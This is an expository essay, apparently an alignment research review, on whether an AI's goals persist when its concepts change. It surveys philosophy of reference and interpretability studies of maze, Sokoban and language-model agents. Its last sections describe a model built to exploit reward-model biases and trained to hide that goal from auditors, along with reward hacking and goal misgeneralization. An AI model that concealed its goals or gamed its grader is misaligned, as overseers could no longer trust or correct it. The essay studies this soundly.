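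Several readers rejected the comparison with humans. One argued that people from 500 years ago, put in charge of the galaxy, would have filled it with what we consider bigotry and cruelty, and would be equally appalled by our choices. Love, jokes and healthy trees seem like the true human values only because in hindsight we picked out the ones that happened to last. Others thought that people from the past would come to agree with us, given enough time to reflect. In the comments, Ruthenis later became less confident, and doubted that even two people alive today would end up with the same utility function. Deliberate protection may have done little to preserve even the values that did last, since friendship and status remained useful.

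Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, accepts the argument for goal protection as a strong default but doesn't think it is conclusive, because an agent can have other desires that favour change. For example, many people are glad that their desires have changed with age, though they may have had no choice.

Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does, through two separate processes. One updates its world model, and the other updates its desires to match a reward function. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's world model but not their desires. If the second process keeps running, the AI's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. An AI that gets reward from human feedback might learn to force people to give good feedback. Switching off the second process avoids this, but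 the first has to stay on because an AI that can't learn about the world is of little use.

The desires then depend on concepts that keep changing. Byrnes describes a concept as a loose bundle of associations, so a goal that points at one rests on "shifting sand". A new situation may match some of the associations very well and others badly. The AI's response would then depend on details of its design. It might form a preference more or less at random, or find something to dislike in every option and do nothing. Or it might replace the confused concept with new ones that have no connection to its desires, and become indifferent.

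This is a problem for goal protection in general, because an agent that guards its goal against retraining keeps the pointer fixed but not the concept it points to. The agent could freeze the concept too, but then nothing it learned could improve the goal. AIXI-atomic, whose concept of carbon is perfectly preserved, is the extreme case.

Byrnes thinks evolution found a partial solution for compassion. On his account, the brain has a learned detector for the presence of other people. The detector is always working but learns only when a person is in front of us, so we don't gradually lose our concern for people who are out of sight. He imagines being offered a small treat in return for destroying a planet of happy aliens that no human will ever meet. He would refuse, although the aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling. The trainers of a diamond-seeking AI could try something similar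 and let its desires change only when a verified diamond was present. This would prevent some kinds of drift, but the AI's detector would still have to apply to things unlike any the AI had encountered.

People may underestimate this last difficulty because of the concepts they usually consider. Byrnes suggests that when people ask whether an unfamiliar way of life counts as human flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them. The concept then appears to extend well to new cases because they apply it using all of their moral reasoning. An AI that had learned the concept without the human reactions behind it could make mistakes that seem blatant to us. A reader replied that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already reasons in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions it must have acquired in training. The reader also thought that people learn much of their morality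 from culture, which a predictive model can also learn.

### Split, merged and dropped concepts

Ngo (2022), in *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, suspects that few human values would survive a much better understanding of the world. One of his examples is disapproval of betting. A sophisticated account of decisions treats every action with an uncertain outcome as a kind of bet, even getting out of bed, which makes "don't bet" hard to endorse. More generally, Ngo thinks human values grew out of rules of thumb, which tend to rely on messy concepts that a better theory breaks up.

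| Change to the concept | Example | Ways the goal could continue |
|---|---|---|
| It splits | "Heat" turns out to cover both fireplaces and chilli peppers | Value both, or only one of them |
| It merges with others | Betting turns out to resemble every other risky action | Object to all risk, to none, or still only to gambling |
| It drops out | A believer who follows God's commands concludes that there is no God | Despair, find the nearest substitute for God, or return to the feelings that came before the doctrine |

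The examples of heat and of God's commands come from Arbital, which prefers the last of the believer's three options. The page compares that option to rescuing the love of warmth rather than the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid. The alternative, for someone who had valued the fluid itself, would be to look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity.

A commenter on Ngo's post didn't think that betting had merged with anything, because buying groceries carries a low risk and placing a bet carries a high one, and a person can object to betting without objecting to buying groceries. That seems right, since a better theory may reveal what two things have in common while still letting the agent tell them apart. The concept is lost only if the agent stops representing the difference, which a network might do if it no longer needed it to predict anything.

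Ruthenis replied to Ngo that real values survive every ontological shift. A child who looks forward to a cake and comes home to find that nobody baked one still likes cake. A believer who loses their faith may likewise still care about God and find the world worse than they had thought, or they may find that they had always cared about something else, such as a sense of purpose. Ruthenis suggested that surviving ontological shifts might be what makes something a value. But if that is a definition, it offers no reassurance about an AI, because we could say that any goal that vanished had never been the AI's real goal.

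Other readers tested the claim on a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences and learns that its universe contains no experiences. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot and saw no problem for his view. The robot's values would be unchanged, but they would no longer give it a reason to prefer one action to another. A person in this position would have other motives to act on, and so would an AI with many shards, though the AI's other motives might be the ones its trainers had hoped to keep weak.

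An agent might also change a goal that it had no need to change. *Value systematization* describes how an agent can replace its existing values with simpler ones that generalise better. The post compares this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after long training, switches to a general rule. An AI that liked diamonds, glittering things and cut stones might simplify these likings into a liking for crystals. A critic answered that general plans don't require general values. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve the economy for their sake without coming to care about the economy itself.

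### What "diamond" refers to

An agent that tries to translate its goal needs to know what its old concept referred to. Philosophers of language have studied the same question about the terms of discarded scientific theories. On one view, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so a radical change of theory would leave the word referring to something else or to nothing. AIXI-atomic's goal works this way, and it refers to nothing because nothing in our universe fits the description "fundamental carbon".

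In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words for natural kinds work differently. People point to samples and use "gold" or "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature, even if they don't yet know what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. He held that an English speaker in 1750 who called it water would have been wrong, even though no chemist of the time could have detected the mistake. On this view, "diamond" referred to a particular arrangement of carbon long before anyone knew about carbon. A new theory changes what people believe about diamonds, but the word still refers to the same thing.

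This account gives the most reason to hope that goals will persist. If the AI wants there to be more of whatever its training samples really were, then learning new physics only teaches it more about what it wants. Cubic zirconia, a different mineral that jewellers use as a cheap imitation, would never have counted, even if it looked identical to diamond through the AI's camera.

But samples belong to many kinds at once. The stones in Turner's training story are crystals, pieces of carbon, gems and things that people pay for. Something has to determine which of these similarities matters. For human speakers, it might be their intentions, or their willingness to defer to experts. It is hard to say what would do this in a network, a difficulty close to Fodor's about flies and dots. Samples also don't always share a single nature. Jade, one of Putnam's examples, turned out to be two different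 minerals.

Hartry Field discussed cases like this in 1973. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass is the same for every observer. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, while rest mass is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum. Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two Newton was referring to, and that "mass" partially denoted each. On his account, a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

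A similar rule could apply to goals. If an agent's old concept partially denotes two things, the agent has a definite preference only where both readings imply the same preference. Where the readings differ, its old goal doesn't determine what it should do.

### Mined and manufactured diamonds

Suppose an AI learned about diamonds when every diamond it encountered came out of the ground. Its world model had a single variable for the number of diamonds. It later learns that factories can grow diamonds with the same arrangement of carbon atoms, and that specialists can tell the two apart by traces of how each stone grew. Its new model has one variable, $M$, for mined diamonds and another, $L$, for diamonds grown in a laboratory. The new goal could be

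$$U_w=M+wL,$$

where $w$ is how much a manufactured diamond counts compared with a mined one. In everything the AI experienced before, $L$ was zero, so $U_w$ equalled $M$ whatever the value of $w$. Every choice of $w$ therefore fits the old goal equally well.

The AI now has to choose between protecting a mine that will yield 1,000 diamonds and building a factory that will produce 50,000.

| How the goal continues | Protect the mine | Build the factory |
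|---|---|---|
| Every diamond counts ($w=1$) | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| A manufactured diamond counts for a fiftieth ($w=0.02$) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only mined diamonds count ($w=0$) | 1,000 | 0 |

All the continuations agree that protecting the mine is better than doing nothing. Under Field's rule, the AI has no definite preference between the mine and the factory. Kripke and Putnam's account favours $w=1$, as long as the shared nature is the arrangement of atoms. But the AI's old beliefs included "diamonds form deep in the Earth", which is true only of mined diamonds, and many people who buy engagement rings would go by that belief.

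More experience wouldn't necessarily settle whether the AI's goal includes factory-made diamonds. If the AI had approached some in training, its goal might always have included them, or it might have mistaken them for mined ones, as a frog might mistake a pellet for a fly.

A network wouldn't have to reason about any of this. Its pointer could survive in several ways, which lead to different goals. If the network kept its old diamond concept and added two narrower ones beneath it, the pointer would still lead to the old concept, and the network would pursue both kinds of diamond. If the old concept gradually narrowed to mined diamonds, perhaps because most of the text it learned from was about jewellery, the goal would narrow too. If the network stopped using the old concept, how strongly it pursued each kind would depend on how much of the old circuitry each new concept happened to share.

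In Arbital's example, an agent that has just learned about neutrons might wonder whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, is really carbon. Its atoms form the same bonds but are heavier. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it, so the answer depends on values as well as facts.

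Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. Including it would barely change the agent's plans, because the agent's score is the time that atoms spend in diamonds, and a carbon-14 atom lasts only about 8,300 years on average before it decays into nitrogen. Over a billion years, it would contribute less than a hundred-thousandth as much as an atom of ordinary carbon. Whether the definition includes manufactured diamonds or only mined ones matters far more, because it determines whether the agent should build factories at all.

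In an interview with AXRP, Armstrong said that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that an extreme change of ontology can leave it unclear what to do. An AI could ask its designers about the unclear cases, which Arbital describes as better than acting on a mixture of the possible answers. But the AI has to find its designers in the new model. If its goal describes them as beings composed of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them. An AI that learned to recognise people in the ordinary way could probably still find them.

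### Goals written in mathematics

Orthogonal, an organisation that does theoretical research on alignment, concludes from such problems that designers shouldn't define an AI's goal by pointing at concepts inside its model. The concepts will break or change as the AI learns, and the goal may not carry over when the AI improves itself. Orthogonal instead wants a goal that consists entirely of mathematics, and a new kind of AI that takes such a goal as its input. This formal goal should be correct from some point onwards, however much the AI learns after that, whereas a learned pointer may be correct only until the ontology changes.

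This would work for a goal such as finding large prime numbers, which no discovery in physics could make ambiguous. A goal about diamonds also has to connect the mathematics to the physical world. The rule that counts 6s with four neighbouring 6s is fully formal, yet AIXI-atomic still ends up trying to make diamonds in a universe that doesn't exist. Orthogonal's approach therefore needs either a formal description of the world that no later discovery will overturn, or a goal that refers to the world in a way that doesn't depend on its physics.

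Byrnes considers the less drastic idea of pointing an AI at a concept sharp enough to remain clear in any future ontology. He doesn't dismiss this, but he knows of no concept that is sharp enough, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for defending against other dangerous AIs. The concept would have to stay sharp in every future the AI could bring about, not just in today's world. For example, helping people without manipulating them seems clear enough in everyday life, but Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that it is very hard to find a principled difference between good advice and manipulation, because people's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence.

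## Maze and Sokoban networks: tracing a goal inside a small network

Nobody has trained a diamond maximiser, but researchers have trained small networks to collect coins, find cheese in mazes and push boxes onto targets, and have looked inside some of them. If the pointer view is right about such a network, it should have a world model and represent whatever it pursues in that model. A theorem bears on whether the network has a world model, but researchers have to examine networks one at a time to find out whether what they pursue is represented there.

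### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at enough long tasks must have learned how its environment works. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent always sees its current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state and then another. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

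An observer who gives such an agent different goals and watches its choices can estimate the probability $P$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent is only half as successful as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate for an outcome with a probability of 0.5 is still within 0.1 of the true value.

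The estimate comes from choices between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose a robot's push opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The observer lets the robot choose whether to aim to open the door at most $k$ times in its next 100 pushes, or more than $k$ times. A competent robot chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and "at most $k$" when $k$ is high. It switches when $k$ is about 70, so the observer can infer that each push has about a 70 per cent chance of opening the door.

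This doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that chooses optimally whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't infer them from its choices. For longer goals, the agent may only need to be competent on average. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the observer still recovered a fairly accurate model.

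As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy it. The theorem also can't show that the agent's goal is about anything in the model, because the goal is supplied from outside and defined over the environment's states. An agent that sees the whole state has no latent variables to infer, so scoring its observation is the same as scoring the world, and the two cleaning robots no longer differ. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, but such an agent could still model a hidden variable without pursuing it.

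The coin, maze and Sokoban networks each had one task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a world model at all.

### Agents that learned the wrong target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which picked it up more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

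Langosco and colleagues found that even this simple agent had learned two different proxies, one in its actor, which chooses actions, and one in its critic, which estimates future reward. The actor moved right, while the critic had learned to value a location.

In another experiment, based on an idea of Hubinger's, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training didn't fully correct this, and the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large. The coin agent was easier to correct. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*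 (2025) rebuilt the maze to test another remedy.

A third agent learned to pursue keys, which it needed to open chests, even though only the chests gave reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Several descriptions of these goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, the coin agent might have been running towards the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests suggested that its goal was to move right.

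### Eleven channels for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always among the 25 squares nearest the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the two. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so this suggests that the cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close in the image.

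About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

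The researchers could also redirect the mouse towards a chosen square by raising one number out of 32,768, at the matching point in one channel. They measured the effect as the average probability per step of following the direct route to that square. Across all squares of mazes with the cheese removed, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These probabilities are for each step, not the whole route, so at 0.647 the mouse would have only about a 1 per cent chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move.

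The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other circuits that respond to cheese. The researchers also computed the difference in activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, while subtracting it did nothing.

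Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. But editing them changes where the network locates the cheese, not its tendency to go to cheese, just as tricking a real mouse into looking behind the wrong wall doesn't change what it likes. The experiment does show part of what a goal pointer requires, a link from something the network represents to the actions it takes. To change the goal itself, the researchers would have had to connect that link to a different object. The network also has at least two competing targets, as in Turner's story about shards, and several channels that carry the same information about one of them, so it has nothing like a single goal slot.

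### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called a DRC learns the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of what pushes do. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations forward as memory.

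In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from a DRC's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan that usually connected boxes to targets. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. It became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before its first move.

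To test whether the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one the player would never use, and to point the player or the box towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the player solved the level by the long route.

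| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on harder levels and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they tried to make the network push a box in each of the other three directions, at least one attempt worked in 82.5 per cent of cases. By the same generous measure, editing which target the player would fill next changed the network's behaviour in only 13.2 per cent of cases. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. By Tugby's behavioural standard, in which a system reaches the same outcome despite disturbances, this is good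 evidence of a goal that outlasts any particular plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly store the paths of the player and the boxes, with different channels for different directions. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

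The weights between these channels show how the plan develops. A high value in the channel for "push right" spreads one square to the right, where the box would end up, so the weights contain part of a model of what a push does. Other weights spread the path backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths cross the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

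Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The 2024 paper had reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The two findings can be reconciled because the paths compete, but the network doesn't appear to add up the penalties that training gave for each step. The path channels don't represent a path's length. A shorter path tends to win because it connects the box to the target sooner.

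This network therefore has a partial world model, and its plans start from a representation of the targets. Eight of its channels mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes and the player. This network provides better evidence for the pointer view than the maze network does, but the evidence concerns the route more than the destination, since the successful edits changed how a box travelled. The failed edits to the next target may be weak evidence either way because, according to the 2025 paper, probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. A more direct experiment would move a target in the channels that represent it, leave the image unchanged, and see where the player pushes the boxes.

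### Maps and goals in language-model agents

Researchers have started to look for the same structure in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. A small neural network, given the model's activations, could identify the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. Its top prediction for the goal's location was within two squares of the true location on average, even on a 15-by-15 grid.

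A player with a wrong map can make bad moves while pursuing the right goal. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves on the decoded map. But overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the decoded map only roughly captures whatever guides the model. The researchers could change the model's choices by inserting activations from a grid with the goal or the player in a different place, but only when they did so in every layer at once.

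The model also moved towards useless objects. In grids that contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, its behaviour resembles that of the agent that hoarded keys, except that it was learned from text.

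Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, give a stronger reason not to equate what a probe can read with what a model pursues. Three language models moved around a grid where they could see only the neighbouring squares and had to remember the rest. A linear probe could rank the possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choice. A direction learned from how activations change with the values of the actions worked better. In a simulated online shop, this method raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

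Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options without reliably using it. But the models may not rank the moves at all. The researchers trained the probe on the correct distances, so it may have combined facts that the models keep separate. In either case, finding the best move with a probe doesn't show that the models are trying to make it.

The most successful edits of this kind are in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position, whose output encodes the next task. They took this output three tokens before the model began to write the code for that task and inserted it into another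 run, where the model correctly described the task in English more than 90 per cent of the time. Inserting it into a program in another language made the model carry out the same task in about 87 per cent of cases.

As it writes, the model appears to reread the instructions, compare them with the code so far and work out what remains. It doesn't store this goal throughout. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the information that a larger set of 250 attention heads took from the instructions, the model carried out the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. They say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single state that persists until the agent achieves it. That requirement seems too strict, because people also retrieve some of their goals from memory when they need them.

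These heads work much like a goal pointer. They select a concept the model already has, and the rest of the network implements it in whichever programming language is in use. But the goal comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the task. The experiment doesn't show whether training gave the model any goals of its own.

### Retargeting the search

If a network's planning machinery could serve any goal, people might be able to choose the goal by hand. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's concept of what they want it to pursue, perhaps the user's intentions, and connect its internal search process to that concept. This requires the network to have a suitable concept, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, and a search process that accepts different goals.

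Wentworth claims that this method would completely remove the problem of a network learning a different goal from the one its designers intended. People would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slight mistake in the target could be disastrous. The target might also stop making sense if the network's basic concepts changed (an ontological shift).

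In the comments, one critic doubted that capable networks would work by search. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then, as with the hospital planner, most of its behaviour depends on which plans it generates, and a new goal doesn't change that.

Wentworth answered that good search methods use heuristics to decide where to look instead of trying everything, and that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores walls, is a useful guide to any destination. Like Carlsmith, Wentworth pointed to people's ability to take on arbitrary tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people or shipping books before Christmas. The critic eventually accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected most of its ability to be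 specialised.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone set the search to maximise the number of pawns instead, the program's heuristics for judging which positions are promising and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. A retargeted network might likewise lose out to networks whose heuristics still suited their goals. A third participant thought a retargeted AI could be less efficient and still be good enough, provided people retargeted all the relevant systems.

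The experiments give each side some support. The Sokoban network extends paths from targets wherever they are on the board, so much of its machinery would work for new target locations. That machinery would probably be far less useful for a new kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets, because the weights that start a path are built to lead boxes to targets. The maze network fits the critics' view better. Its edited target competes with a tendency to head for the corner, and the edits are weakest where the two conflict. The coding model is the easiest to retarget, but its training had already prepared it to follow all kinds of instructions.

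### Is the edited variable a concept?

The 11 channels might represent cheese as a kind of object or just respond to a patch of colour. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that colour matters a lot. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found that even "yellow" was an imprecise description of what the agents pursued. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones. When 100 agents that differed only in their random starting conditions had to choose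 between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test partly predicted whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Agents that score equally well in training can thus respond to different features of the same object.

Nobody has shown that the cheese channels work in the same way, but the maze network's lack of memory is a more general reason to doubt that they represent a concept. The network's only input is the current image, so whatever it pursues must be a function of that image, like the objective $f(O)$ of the robot that taped a photo over its camera. If someone replaced the cheese with a perfect replica while the mouse watched, one step later the network would treat the replica as cheese. The channels are better described as a visual feature with a location. The Sokoban network does have a memory,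 but the game hides nothing from the player, so in the experiments the network never had to distinguish a target from the appearance of one.

Researchers could test for a concept by changing what the agent believes, as with the yellow discs that might be buttons, but they would need a network with memory. A curtain could sometimes hide the cheese after the mouse has seen it. Some pieces could be plastic, which the mouse could learn only from a sign near the entrance. If the channels represent the cheese itself, they should stay active when the curtain closes and become inactive for a piece the sign identified as plastic. Editing them should then send the mouse to a piece it would otherwise have ignored, without any change to the image. If the channels follow the picture instead, the network's goal is closer to the frog's black dot than to a fly.

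The grid that Luo and colleagues used meets part of this requirement, because the language models had to remember squares they could no longer see, and a probe could recover the remembered map very accurately. But the grid had no counterpart to the plastic cheese. Language models are well suited to that part of the test, since researchers can change what a model believes about an object by prompting it or training it on more text.

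## Language models with edited beliefs: testing what a goal refers to

For a language model, the counterpart of the plastic cheese is a false claim about its grader, the program or network that scores its output during training. The model never observes what the grader wants and has to infer it. If the model pursues "whatever my grader wants", it chooses the action $a$ that maximises something like

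$$\sum_w P(w)\,m(a,w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability the model gives to the grader wanting $w$, and $m(a,w)$ is how well the action fits that wish. Suppose the grader prefers one of two styles of code. If the model's probability for the second style rises from 20 to 90 per cent, the model should switch to that style, even if nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so. A bundle of habits leads straight from the task to the code without using $P(w)$, so the same change of belief should make no difference.

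To run this test, researchers have to change one belief and nothing else. If they state the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may not believe it, or may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the second problem. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

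They therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that take some false claim for granted, and researchers train the model under study to predict this text. Beliefs learned this way seem sturdier than prompted ones. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models give up prompted beliefs more easily when someone argues with them, even when they have been trained to believe whatever a marked part of the prompt contains.

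### A model that exploits its reward model

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used documents of this kind to build a model with a secret goal, and challenged four teams to identify the goal. The model exploited biases in reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges when developers train a language model on human preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

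The researchers first trained the new model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to answers that include chocolate in any recipe, end with film recommendations, or name variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six answers, four of them under instructions to maximise the reward model's score. They paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. This stage covered 46 biases. The researchers held out another five and tried to remove every example where one of those five could have applied.

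Preference training made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. A separate habit for each rewarded behaviour can't explain the increase on the held-out biases, because training never rewarded exploiting them. Imitation of the documents can't fully explain it either, since the model had read them before the increase.

But the spread depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filter missed some answers that lacked a held-out bias where it could have applied, so the model learned from them to leave it out. In preference training, both answers in a pair usually lacked the held-out bias, so the model learned nothing about it from comparing them.

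Even the successful version might have learned "do the odd things in those documents" rather than "do what reward models like". To test which it had learned, the researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model with a goal about reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. The Llama model showed only a small difference, which could be due to chance. In a version of the original model based on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. For the rebuilt Llama model, the evidence that its behaviours have something in common is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its goal refers to reward models.

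The model's confessions are also evidence against its goal being a clean pointer to reward model approval. According to the documents, one bias of reward models is that they give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. A model that consistently pursued their approval should therefore have kept quiet about its goal. Yet after preference training, it often confessed when questioned by an automated interrogator. In one conversation, it blamed its film recommendations on biased reward models and added that reward models punish such admissions. Confessions fell close to zero only after a third stage trained the model directly to conceal its goal.

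The third stage also made two of the original auditors' methods fail almost every time on the rebuilt model. One method asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the other asked it to continue a third-person description of "the assistant". With the original model, these methods had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, respectively.

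Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. Among the 20 most active features at the start of the model's answers, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population, adding a needless decimal place or urging someone to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about the biases. In the original Llama, it is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and also on text about machine learning.

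If one concept drives all these behaviours, the pointer view predicts a shared feature. But the researchers didn't switch the feature off to see whether the behaviours stopped. That test matters because the grid experiments with language models showed that a network can represent information without using it. The researchers are also unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the goal.

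### Setting the grader against other authorities

In that experiment, people deliberately gave the model its goal. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces a similar goal by itself. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent that learned to drive a boat in circles for points. The agent was hacking its reward but not seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward or a grader. But a model might consider faking a program's tests, predict that the grader would notice, and write a genuine program instead. That model is reward-seeking, although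 it behaves exactly as the designers wanted.

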